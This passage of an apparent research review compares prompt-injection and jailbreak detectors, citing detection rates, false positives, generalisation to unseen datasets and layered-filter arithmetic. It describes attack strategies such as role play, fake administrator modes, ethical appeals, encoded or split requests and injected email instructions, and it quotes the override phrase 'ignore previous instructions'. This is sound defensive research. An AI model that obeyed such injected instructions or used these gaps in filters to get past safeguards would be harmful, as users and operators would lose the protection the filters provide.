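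The text around the command could have affected the result in other ways, for example by making the command more prominent. Ye and colleagues report that the link remained when they compared texts of the same general kind, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They probed only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

#### A shared cause for some jailbreaks

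Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in a family of jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted source. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the least role confusion to 90% in the group with the most. Some jailbreaks and some injections therefore seem to work for the same reason, and a detector for role confusion might catch both.

The paper suggests future research on such a detector, which would compare a text's real role with the role that the probe measures and raise an alarm if they differ. Role Confusion, one of the detectors that Gupta and Tembey compared, works on a similar principle but made many errors.

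Such a detector would not cover jailbreaks in general. Ye and colleagues say that jailbreaking is the broader category and that they studied only jailbreaks that impersonate a more trusted role. Anna's request for a rude speech in a play comes from a user and sounds like a user's message. Its measured role therefore matches its real one, and there is no mismatch for the detector to flag.

They also argue against relying on recognizing known attacks. A model that learns to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will treat the user's own upload requests the same way. Similarly, a prompt filter that flagged every risky action to make up for missing source information could catch more injections, but it would also interfere with the tasks people use an assistant for.

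### Can one filter learn to catch both?

The results so far come mostly from filters with a narrower purpose, so they don't prove that a single filter can't do both jobs. SelfGrader is the strongest counterexample here. Zhang and colleagues designed it to detect jailbreaks by having a language model grade each prompt, but they also tested it on prompt injections:

| Filter | Injections that passed the filter | Injections that succeeded |
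|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100% | 1.33% |
| SelfDefend | 19.33% | 0% |
| SelfGrader | 5.33% | 0% |

SelfGrader stopped almost 95% of the injections, close to its average of 97.5% for six families of jailbreaks on the same target model. SelfDefend, which also uses a language model to examine the prompt, stopped about 81% of the injections, while Llama Guard stopped none.

SelfGrader's instructions help explain this, since they tell the model to consider misuse through prompt injection, jailbreaks and manipulation of the system prompt. Naming the attack also helped Fomin's judge, though much less.

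In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed what SelfGrader blocks by editing its instructions and examples. With its usual examples, it blocked fewer than 1% of the questions in two medical datasets. After they added medical questions to the forbidden categories and the graded examples, it blocked 94.3% and 92.7%, while false positives on a set of general instructions rose only from 1.36% to 1.40%. A developer can therefore add a new category without training a new model. This may not work as well for injections, which, unlike medical questions, may have no recognisable subject.

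A more serious weakness of the injection result is that none of the sets of harmless prompts consisted of emails or retrieved documents. They contained general instructions, sensitive-sounding questions, maths problems and programming tasks. We therefore know that SelfGrader stops injections, but not how often it would stop a harmless email. Fomin's security-analyst judge had a similar detection rate but was useless for email.

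The success rates in the table are weak evidence about the filters. Every injection passed Llama Guard, but only 1.33% succeeded, so the target model must have resisted nearly all of them. The paper also generally defines success as a harmful or policy-violating answer. By that definition, a summary that ended with "pineapple" because Tom's email contained that instruction might not count as a successful attack.

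#### A detector trained on several attacks

Fomin's own detector, a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, learned from jailbreaks, indirect injections, harmful requests and extraction attempts together. For each test, he left the dataset in question out of the training data. He also adjusted the threshold to give the probe the same false-positive rate as each of the other filters, which makes for a fairer comparison:

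| False-positive rate | Filter | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| 4.4% | Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% |
| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

The probe caught jailbreaks and indirect injections at similar rates at each setting, so one detector can evidently cover both without being much weaker on either. But even at the highest false-positive rate, it missed more than a third of each, and Llama Guard was far better at catching plain harmful requests.

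According to the paper's introduction, the probe beats all three other filters on indirect injections at equal false-positive rates. The figures above don't support this for Prompt Guard 2, which caught 37.3% to the probe's 20.5%. The size of the probe's lead over Llama Guard is also somewhat uncertain, because another table lists the probe's detection rate for indirect injections as only 53.1%, even at a slightly higher false-positive rate of 3.7%.

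Fomin also left whole categories of datasets out of the training data. When he left out all the indirect-injection datasets, the probe classified 61.6% of the prompts in them correctly, compared with 62.3% when he left out only the dataset being tested. Nearly all those prompts were attacks, so these figures are close to detection rates. What the probe learned from other attacks apparently carried over to indirect injections, and training on other indirect injections added little.

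This is some of the best evidence that the two problems overlap, but the remaining training data was not limited to jailbreaks. It still included password-extraction attempts and four mixed collections in which some prompts try to hijack instructions. Transfer was also much weaker for harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when the training data left out both datasets of such requests.

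### A model that receives the source of every token

Zhang, Huang and Gu instead build information about the source of text into the target model. Their system is therefore not a prompt filter, and it works only for developers who can change and retrain the model. But it is a useful test of the idea that source matters more than wording, and they report that it also stops jailbreaks in untrusted text.

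The wrapper gives every token one of four labels: system prompt, the model's own earlier output, user or other trusted text, and untrusted outside text. The model adds this label to its representation of the token. The label then affects attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes a new one. The attention score between token i and an earlier token j is:

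aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first part is the usual measure of how relevant the earlier token is, based on the two tokens' content. Here q and k are lists of numbers the model calculates for the tokens, and d is the length of each list. The second part, B, is a learned number that depends only on the two tokens' source labels, rᵢ and rⱼ. It is strongly negative when an answer or user token would otherwise draw on untrusted text.

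For example, if two earlier tokens are equally relevant, each normally gets half the attention. If one comes from an untrusted source and B is −5 (an invented value), its share falls to e⁻⁵ / (1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.7%. B doesn't depend on the wording of the untrusted text, so an attacker can't remove the penalty by writing a more convincing instruction.

Zhang, Huang and Gu trained the changed models first on about 105,000 general examples, then on 60,200 examples designed to teach them to ignore injections. The table shows how often injections succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three datasets not used in training.

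| Version of the model | PI-Attack | DataSentinel test set | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Same kind of training, no source labels | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Source labels | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |

Training without source labels produced most of the improvement on this model, and adding the labels stopped nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded. The DataSentinel percentages are consistent with a test of only 58 injections, so 8.6% would be five attacks. The labels made a bigger difference on Mistral-7B, where 17.8% of the PI-Attack injections succeeded without them and 0.03% with them.

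When the researchers set B to zero in the finished Llama model, 68% to 90% of injections succeeded, many more than against the original model. The finished model therefore depends heavily on B for protection.

#### What the labels assume

The training examples make the task easier than it would be in practice. In each example with an attack, the researchers inserted an injection into a document. Only the injected passage is labeled "untrusted", and the rest counts as trusted. To label Tom's email this way, the wrapper would have to know in advance which sentence was the attack, which is what a filter is supposed to find out.

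The simple alternative is to label the whole email as untrusted. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that the model would then suppress useful content as strongly as an injected instruction. That would be a problem if Anna wanted a summary. In their test of general usefulness, their modified Llama-3-8B did about as well as the original on ordinary open-ended prompts, but such prompts don't test how well it can work with documents it has learned to ignore.

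They suggest either dividing sources into finer categories, or suppressing mixed sources less strongly and adding a detector that looks at the content. With the second option, the developer would again depend on a filter to find the attack, at least in documents that the assistant needs to read.

#### What the jailbreak result leaves open

To test jailbreaks, Zhang, Huang and Gu took prompts from WildJailbreak, labeled them as untrusted outside text and put them beside a harmless task. The original versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B gave harmful answers in 8.4%, 37.3% and 41.0% of cases, respectively. With source labels, all three rates fell to zero, although the training included no examples specifically about jailbreaks.

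This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on recognising a particular kind of attack. But by the definitions used here, the experiment tests jailbreaks delivered by indirect injection, such as one in a stranger's email. The model can ignore the jailbreak completely and still do what the user asked.

A jailbreak typed by the user is different because it is the user's request. It would carry the "user" label, and the design deliberately leaves attention to user text unrestricted. If Anna asks for her rude speech, the model has to read the request to answer it, and the source label doesn't mark the request as one to refuse. The paper doesn't test this case, so its zero success rate doesn't show whether the model resists jailbreaks from its own users.

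The test also compares the finished models only with the originals, not with the version that had the same kind of training but no source labels. That version had already stopped most injections on Llama-3-8B. Some of the drop in jailbreaks may therefore come from training the models to stick to the user's task, but the results don't show how much.

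## Do the scores hold up on attacks worded in new ways?

Most filters do worse on attacks that differ from the ones their makers collected. How much worse depends on what has changed, and an attack can be new in three ways:

- A paraphrase makes the same attempt in other words. "Ignore previous instructions" might become "pay no attention to what you read earlier".
- A new attack type uses a different strategy. A filter trained on prompts that give the model a role to play might meet its first prompt that argues from ethics.
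- A new dataset comes from other people, who collected and labeled their prompts in their own way. Length, format, subject and even the meaning of "attack" can all change at once, for harmless prompts as well as attacks.

Researchers have mostly tested filters on new types of attack and new datasets. The effect of paraphrasing is harder to isolate, because a new dataset changes the wording along with other things, so a drop in detection doesn't show which change caused it.

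### Hand-written rules against a small learned classifier

In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) compared hand-written rules with a learned classifier that is almost as simple. Both are layers of Parapet, a filter he develops. The rule layer has 75 patterns covering ten categories of attack. The learned layer is a linear classifier trained on 5,000 prompts from public collections.

The classifier breaks text into fragments of three to five characters. The three-character fragments of "ignore" are "ign", "gno", "nor" and "ore", and the first three also occur in "ignoring". Each fragment has a learned weight, and the classifier flags a prompt if the weights of its fragments, plus a constant, add up to more than zero. A regular expression fails to match if one required word is missing, but this classifier can still flag the prompt if the many small weights of its other fragments add up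 to enough.

| Filter | Precision | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 75 hand-written patterns | 99.2% | 14.1% |
| Classifier over character fragments | 88.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 88.7% | 44.4% |

The rules were almost always right when they matched, but they missed six of every seven attacks. The classifier missed only ten of 248 attacks, but it flagged 31 of the 276 harmless prompts. That 11% false-positive rate would be too high for most filters that block automatically. Corll intends the classifier as a first layer, with later layers to examine what it flags. It takes well under a millisecond per prompt, compared with a median of 49 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2.

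The two figures for the rules don't fit a test set with 248 attacks. Detecting 14.1% of them would mean 35 correct alarms, which would give a precision of 100% with no false alarms or 97.2% with one. The figures probably come from a larger set, although the paper describes it as the same one. The rules would very likely do worse on either set, because the gap in detection is more than 80 points.

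A more important limit is that the test prompts were similar to the classifier's training data, covering the same four languages and eight categories of attack. Corll checked that no test prompt was identical to a training prompt. The check was needed because an earlier version of his comparison data shared 18.6% of its test prompts with the training set, but test prompts could still closely resemble training prompts. The 96% therefore measures how well the classifier recognises further examples of familiar attacks. Prompt Guard 2, by contrast, was not trained on this collection.

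Corll tried to test paraphrases, using variants of prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection. His classifier and Prompt Guard 2 each caught about 21% of them. He later found that the variants were plain harmful requests with no attempt to override instructions, so he no longer treats the result as a test of injection detection. He leaves open whether the classifier would catch an injection reworded to keep its meaning but contain none of the usual fragments.

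The classifier's errors on harmless text suggest that it depends heavily on wording. It flagged 51.9% of 2,386 security documents that quote or discuss attacks. Raising its threshold from 0 to 2 reduced this to 12.3%. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3% of the documents at its usual setting.

### Attack types missing from the training data

A fairer test of novelty removes a whole strategy from the training data. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, did this with jailbreaks in English:

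1. They sorted a few hundred jailbreaks by hand according to strategy.
2. They trained classifiers on these labels and used them to label the rest of their roughly 1,480 jailbreaks.
3. They removed every jailbreak of one type, then trained a BERT filter on the other types and on harmless prompts.
4. They tested the filter on the missing type, and repeated the process for each of the five types with enough examples.

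| Type left out of training | Detected |
|---|---|
| The model plays a character | 96% |
| The model poses as a more powerful model | 100% |
| The model enters a special administrator mode | 100% |
| The model simulates being jailbroken | 96% |
| The prompt makes an ethical case for breaking the rules | 92% |

These rates are high, and overall accuracy was at least 99%, so there can't have been many false alarms. For comparison, the same kind of filter caught 98.3% of jailbreaks when it was trained on all types.

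Hawkins and colleagues point out that three of the five types are similar, since they all tell the model that it has gained special privileges. When the researchers removed one of these, the other two remained. No other type resembles the ethical appeal, and the filter missed 8% of those prompts, the largest share in the table. The researchers conclude that the more a jailbreak's strategy differs from known ones, the less likely a filter is to catch it.

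Machine-made labels weaken the test further. The labeling classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, but a prompt they mislabeled could stay in the training data when the rest of its type was removed. A jailbreak can also combine strategies, so a filter may have learned parts of the removed type from prompts with other labels.

The researchers tested only BERT on the missing types, so the study doesn't show whether a filter that needs less computing power could do the same. On known types, a set of decision trees that used only word frequencies caught 95.7% of jailbreaks, close to BERT's 98.3%. Logistic regression on the same word frequencies caught 84.8%.

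All these jailbreaks also came from the same two collections, whichever type was left out of training. A filter could benefit from anything the prompts in a collection have in common, such as their length or the websites they came from. To remove that advantage, a tester has to leave out a whole collection.

### Whole datasets missing from the training data

The leave-one-dataset-out test measures how well a filter detects attacks from a dataset it wasn't trained on. Fomin applied it to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. He merged two password-extraction datasets that use the same system prompt, which left 17. He then trained a linear probe on 16 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each dataset had been the test set.

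The usual alternative is cross-validation. The tester shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and uses each part in turn to test a filter trained on the other four. Each test prompt is new to the filter, but it was trained on thousands of others from the same dataset.

| Model that supplies the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
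| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports a gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model give 16.9. Even the smaller drops are serious. On the Llama model, the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outranks an attack rose from about 4 to 88 in 1,000.

Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes to calculate the AUC, because a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. But pooling doesn't affect the results within single datasets, and some of those are also poor. With the Llama model, the AUC was 0.994 on one unseen dataset but only 0.655 on BIPIA, the set of indirect injections.

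Six of the datasets have an official test portion, so Fomin could compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar datasets more directly, although the two columns don't use exactly the same prompts.

| Dataset | Contents | Other prompts from it in training | None in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
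| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron row matters most for an assistant like Anna's. The Enron emails are all harmless, but the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of them when it had not trained on them, up from 0.8% when it had. This is probably because most of the emails left in the training data carried injections. A developer who relied on the lower figure would expect a false alarm on about one in 125 emails and might get one in six.

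A larger model did not reliably help. In a partial test, Llama-3.3-70B averaged about 83% accuracy, compared with 82% for the 8B model. On InjecAgent, the set of simulated tool-use attacks, the 70B model's final-layer probe detected 64.8% of attacks, compared with 98.9% for the 8B model's. The probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of them.

Fomin left each of his two jailbreak datasets out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. The probe classified 70.8% of the prompts correctly, and 69.8% when he left out both datasets at once, so training on the other jailbreak dataset had helped little. His detector differs from the BERT filter that succeeded on jailbreak types missing from its training data, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a new jailbreak strategy can be easier to detect in a dataset the filter was trained on than a familiar strategy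 is in a new dataset.

#### How a classifier learns the dataset

For the 11 datasets in which every prompt has the same label, recognising the dataset is enough to get the label right. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as his probe, and 96.6% using a different representation of the prompts, compared with about 5.6% for guessing.

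That second representation comes from a sparse autoencoder, a program that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, here from 4,096 numbers to 131,072. About 47 of those features are active for a typical token. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as role play or email formatting, so researchers can examine what a classifier relies on.

Fomin's retention metric measures how much a feature's weight depends on any one dataset:

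rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. Suppose email formatting has a weight of −2.0, which makes a prompt look harmless, and the weight shrinks to −0.4 without the Enron emails. If no other omission gives a lower ratio, the retention is −0.4 / −2.0 = 0.2. A feature that doesn't depend on any one dataset has a retention near 1, and a negative value means the weight changed sign.

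Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on the Llama model, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. These counts depend on the chosen cut-off. On the Llama model, a cut-off of 0.3 would give 7 shortcuts and 0.7 would give 28.

Six of the 14 were active much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts. This made them look like good evidence, so they would be hard to find without leaving datasets out. One kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

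Deleting all 14 shortcut features only lowered the average AUC from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin doesn't blame the shortcuts for the gap. The classifier had other features that served the same purpose. Some of the gap may also come from differences in what datasets count as an attack. WildGuardTest and the JavelinGuard paper, for example, classify the novel translation differently, and a filter that learns one definition will score lower under the other.

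#### Why the standard remedies failed

Fomin tried seven methods from other areas of machine learning for making classifiers work on unfamiliar data, using Llama for the first six and Gemma for the last.

| Remedy | Change in result on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training that penalises signs of the dataset | +0.4, but unstable |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
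| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Deleting shortcut features | +0.7 |

Methods that weight or balance prompts change how much each prompt counts in training, but they don't stop the classifier from using clues about the dataset. The other methods try to remove those clues, which works only if the clues are separate from the signs of an attack.

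The features the probe uses to detect attacks seem to overlap with those that identify datasets. About 9.2% of the probe's weight, measured by length, pointed in the 16 directions that identify datasets, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Removing those directions raised the result on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The result on InjecAgent may have fallen because a tool result in the prompt both identifies that dataset and shows where an injection could be, so removing the information that identifies the dataset also removes information needed to detect the attack.

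Fomin did not search every setting of these methods and doesn't claim that the gap is impossible to close. Adding more training data of the same kind doesn't always help. Accuracy on the email injections rose by 9.9 points when he also removed the other two indirect-injection datasets from training.

### How simple classifiers did in IBM's benchmark

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025) also held out datasets, but with classifiers that take the text itself as input. They compared 15 defences against jailbreaks. They trained four of these on 18 datasets, then tested them on new prompts from those datasets and on nine other datasets. The simplest of the four was a random forest that used only single words and punctuation marks. The other three were fine-tuned language models. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the paper's precision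 figures and prompt counts.

| Classifier | Attacks detected, familiar → new datasets | Harmless prompts flagged, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.8% → 39.6% | 0.1% → under 0.1% |
| BERT | 91.7% → 74.7% | 0.5% → 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% → 75.5% | 0.3% → 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% → 91.0% | 0.4% → 2.9% |

DeBERTa's detection rate held up well on the new datasets, but its false-positive rate was about seven times as high, so the detection rate alone does not reflect most of the decline in performance.

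The random forest lost more than a third of its detections, and Zizzo and colleagues conclude that it doesn't generalise well. But its AUC on the new datasets was 0.951, slightly higher than BERT's 0.945, so it ranked unfamiliar attacks about as well as BERT did. The forest flagged only about two of 10,327 harmless prompts, which suggests that its threshold was too strict for the new data. A lower threshold might have caught many of the attacks it missed.

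The fine-tuned classifiers also compared well with much larger ready-made filters. On the nine new datasets, Llama Guard 2 detected 49.7% of attacks. IBM's own Granite Guardian detected 94.4%, more than DeBERTa, but flagged about 5% of harmless prompts. Those filters were trained on different data, so the datasets weren't necessarily new to them.

Zizzo and colleagues offer two explanations for this result. Public datasets may already cover the variety of jailbreaks, so a small classifier is good enough. Or large models may detect new attacks better, but the available datasets aren't varied enough to show it. The test can't show which is right, partly because it contains only 376 new attacks. The 95% interval for DeBERTa's detection rate is about 88% to 94%, and it would be wider if it accounted for many of the prompts coming from the same source.

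### Three tests with three different winners

A single average over new datasets can hide the fact that different filters succeed on different ones. Akinrele and Gowda therefore kept three test sets separate, each with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts:

- The first has 384 harmful requests from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions.
- The second has 339 injections and the 339 harmless prompts of NotInject, which contain words typical of attacks.
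- The third has 1,993 injections and 1,993 harmless prompts from Qualifire, with no deliberate lookalikes.

They trained every model three times, each time on a different random selection of just 694 prompts from three other datasets. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the detection rate at 1% false positives across the three runs.

| Model | Familiar datasets | Harmful requests | Injections and lookalikes | Qualifire |
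|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 28% ± 23 | 11% ± 4 | 23% ± 9 | 4% ± 1 |
| Word frequencies and attack flags | 28% ± 16 | 11% ± 1 | 1% ± 0.5 | 1% ± 0.3 |
| RoBERTa | 55% ± 10 | 44% ± 4 | 11% ± 11 | 10% ± 2 |
| RoBERTa and structural scores | 56% ± 7 | 46% ± 3 | 28% ± 4 | 12% ± 1 |
| DeBERTa | 74% ± 12 | 34% ± 0.4 | 35% ± 19 | 10% ± 5 |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are fine-tuned text classifiers. DeBERTa was the best of these five models on familiar data but did worse than RoBERTa on harmful requests. No model caught more than about one in eight of the Qualifire injections at this limit.

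Which model does best also depends on the measure. On the set with lookalikes, the word-frequency model had the best F1 averaged over attacks and harmless prompts (0.81), but DeBERTa detected more attacks at a 1% false positive rate. On Qualifire, a model that combined sentence embeddings with structural scores had the best F1 but caught only 6% of attacks at the stricter setting.

The standard deviations are large because a few high-scoring harmless prompts decide the threshold. With 339 harmless prompts, a limit of 1% allows only three false alarms. The familiar test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so its 1% limit allows none. The Qualifire figures are steadier because its limit allows 19 false alarms.

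#### When extra attack wording makes a filter worse

The second row of the table shows that adversarial anchors can make detection worse. The basic model counts words and two-word phrases. Akinrele and Gowda added anchors that flag obvious signs of an attack, such as attempts to override instructions, mentions of the system prompt and changes of role. On familiar data, the anchors helped a little at looser false-positive limits, raising detection at 10% false positives from 68% to 80%. On the set with lookalikes, they cut detection at 1% false positives from 23% to 1%.

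The likely reason is that such wording appeared mainly in attacks during training, so the flags received large weights. Harmless prompts in NotInject contain the same wording, so their scores rise. The threshold then has to rise too, which leaves most attacks below it. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.78, so a different threshold could not have fully restored performance.

LLM Guard, a toolkit for protecting language-model applications, had similar trouble with lookalikes. Its injection scanner is ProtectAI's filter, which Akinrele and Gowda used without further training. At 1% false positives, it caught none of the 339 injections in the set with lookalikes, and at 5% it caught one (0.3%). On Qualifire, it caught more attacks at both false-positive rates than the best of their own models in the comparison. If a developer tested LLM Guard on only one of these sets, their decision to use it would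 depend on which set they picked.

The structural scores from the Instruction Boundary Violation Score gave mostly small gains. Adding them to RoBERTa raised detection at 1% false positives by about two points on both harmful requests and Qualifire. Each gain is smaller than the spread of results for RoBERTa alone across the three runs. The gains may still be real, since both versions used the same training selections, but three runs are too few to be sure.

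On the set with lookalikes, detection rose from 11% to 28% only when the model received each structural signal separately. With just the total score, detection was 10%. The gain also disappeared when the limit was loosened to 10% false positives, where plain RoBERTa detected 57% and the version with separate signals 53%.

Qualifire was also one of the datasets Fomin left out of training. His probe, trained on roughly 100,000 other prompts, classified 77.8% of Qualifire's prompts correctly. The best of Akinrele and Gowda's own models reached 73% after training on 694 prompts. The two studies used different detectors and slightly different mixes of prompts, but the much larger training set seems to have improved accuracy surprisingly little. When the training data included other Qualifire prompts, Fomin's probe reached 95.8%.

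### What might help with new wording

#### Decoding the prompt first

If an attacker only changes how the text is written down, the filter can try to change it back. Rule filters do this on a small scale when they normalise text. Reflex-Guard, a filter from August 2026, decodes prompts before scoring them, and its reported detection rate on encoded prompts rose from 7% to 100%.

The result is plausible because a decoded attack may contain the exact wording that a filter already recognises. But it covers only encoded prompts, not paraphrases in plain English, where there is nothing to decode. A decoder can also help only with encodings it can identify.

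#### Training on paraphrases

Hawkins and colleagues made extra training examples by translating prompts into Spanish and back into English, then replacing some words with synonyms. In early experiments, this order improved accuracy. They think this is because translation simplifies the text and the synonyms restore some variety.

They don't report how large the improvement was, and they didn't test the finished filter on a separate set of paraphrases, on prompts in other languages, or on jailbreaks made of random-looking characters. Both steps also keep the original strategy. They might train a filter to treat "disregard earlier directions" much like "ignore previous instructions", but they can't add an ethical appeal to training data that has none.

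#### Matching harmless prompts to attacks

Corll tries to keep the classifier from relying on shortcuts, such as assuming that long prompts are attacks. He sorts the training data into 32 groups, one for each combination of eight attack categories and four languages. Within each group, he matches attacks and harmless prompts for format, topic and approximate length, so these features give the classifier little help in telling them apart. He filled 31 of the groups but could not find enough valid attacks for the last, which was in Russian.

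In an earlier version of the project, he mixed matched and unmatched data in different proportions. The average F1 over three runs was 0.788 with only unmatched data and 0.837 with only matched data, and no mixture did better. This is a useful gain without a larger model. But he has not tested the method by leaving whole datasets out of training, so we don't know whether it would narrow the gap that Fomin found. The classifier with the 51.9% false-positive rate on security documents was trained on matched data, so matching did not enable it to distinguish quoted attacks from real ones.

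#### Updating the filter as attacks appear

A developer can also accept that a filter will miss some new attacks and try to update it quickly. AdaptiveGuard does this for jailbreaks by treating prompts that differ from its training data as possible new attacks and learning from them. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that a developer could retrain their random forest whenever a new dataset becomes available, because it takes little time to train, but they did not test repeated updates.

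Even if searching for unusual prompts works on jailbreaks, it may not work on indirect injections. The filter might never pick out Tom's request to forward an invoice. It could also flag a harmless prompt on a new subject, since that differs from the training data too. Someone has to check the labels before the filter learns from them, and until then the first examples of a new attack can still get through.

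## How much protection does a filter add to a live system?

A developer can't tell from a filter's detection rate how many attacks will succeed. The target model may refuse an attack that the prompt filter misses. If the model complies, some wrappers use an output filter that may block the answer before the user receives it. An attack counts towards the whole system's attack success rate only if it gets through all three stages.

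The protection a filter adds is the attack success rate without it minus the rate with it. Even an excellent filter adds little if the model already resists most attacks. In the SelfGrader experiments, for example, a perfect filter could have lowered the success rate by only ten percentage points.

### From detection to attack success

Suppose that a tester sends 1,000 attacks to a system. Without filters, the target model complies with 400 of them, for an attack success rate of 40%. The prompt filter detects 80% of attacks, and the output filter catches half of the harmful answers. If each stage fails independently of the others, the number of successful attacks is:

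1,000 · 0.20 · 0.40 · 0.50 = 40

The two filters together cut the success rate from 40% to 4%. The prompt filter alone would cut it to 8%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. The 200 attacks that the prompt filter misses may include more than their share of the 400 that work, perhaps because careful wording helps against both the filter and the model. They may also include fewer, if an attack has to be blatant to work. The prompt filter detects 800 of the 1,000 attacks in every row of this table:

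| Attacks that the prompt filter flags | Working attacks that reach the model | Left after the output filter | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 of the 400 that work, 480 of the other 600 | 80 | 40 | 4% |
| 240 of the 400 that work, 560 of the other 600 | 160 | 80 | 8% |
| 380 of the 400 that work, 420 of the other 600 | 20 | 10 | 1% |

The output filter may also do poorly on the attacks that the prompt filter misses. If it caught only a quarter of the harmful answers in the second row, 120 attacks (12%) would succeed. The same 80% detection rate can therefore result in a success rate of 1% or 12%.

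### Where real failures overlap

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks against whole systems. They took 417 harmful requests from public benchmarks and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject. They turned the harmful requests into jailbreaks and sent them to seven target models. The paper refers to eight attack types but lists ten methods. Six filters checked the prompts, and five also checked the answers. GPT-4 judged which attacks succeeded.

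For jailbreaks that reword a request and place it in an invented scenario, whether the filter missed a prompt was nearly independent of whether the model complied with it. With no filter, about 85% of these attacks succeeded on Mistral-7B. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 34% of the prompts, so 56% of attacks would have succeeded if the two failures were independent, and 53% did. Llama Guard flagged 85% of the prompts, so about 13% would have succeeded, and 10% did. These figures cover only the filters' check on prompts.

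Filters are sometimes worse at detecting the attacks that succeed against the model, which reduces the protection they add. Xin and colleagues found that jailbreaks rarely succeeded on the two Llama models, but the ones that did were harder for filters to detect. For prompt injections, two of the detectors that Gupta and Tembey compared were also better at recognising attacks that failed.

Using the same filter on both prompts and answers gives less protection than multiplying its two error rates would suggest. The table shows Llama Guard's results for three jailbreak families on Mistral-7B. The independent figures are calculated from the two columns before them.

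| Jailbreak family | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the answer | Missed in both, if independent | Missed in both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated, in readable text | 33% | 19% | 6% | 13% |
| Refined by another language model | 13% | 24% | 3% | 9% |
| Refined by another language model in a branching search | 13% | 31% | 4% | 8% |

At least 94% of these attacks succeeded without a filter, so few of the unflagged answers can have been refusals. The filter checks prompts and answers for the same forbidden subjects, which may be why it misses the same cases in both. A different filter for the answers might miss fewer of the same cases, but the study didn't test this.

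### What "at least one filter" means

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak technique they tested. Their main measure is the pass rate, the share of attacks that a filter flags in neither the prompt nor the answer. Here are some of the results for Mistral-7B:

| Jailbreak family | Success without a filter | Pass rate: OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | GradSafe (prompts only) | o3 as judge |
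|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated, in readable text | 98% | 37% | 13% | 24% | 5% |
| Refined in a branching search | 98% | 28% | 8% | 11% | 1% |
| Requests split into parts | 67% | 29% | 26% | 91% | 2% |
| Requests presented as code | 42% | 64% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

GradSafe looks for patterns in the target model's gradients, which measure how changes in its weights would affect its output. The o3 judge is a reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers also tested jailbreaks that escalate over a conversation, but only on two commercial models. OpenAI's moderation filter let through 22% to 23% of these jailbreaks, while Llama Guard let through 4% and o3 let through 1%.

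The pass rate also includes attacks that the model refused. For requests presented as code, OpenAI's filter passed 64% of attacks, but only 42% succeeded with no filter. Some of the data are also inconsistent. For requests split into parts, the paper gives OpenAI's detection rate on prompts as 70% in one place and 32% in another.

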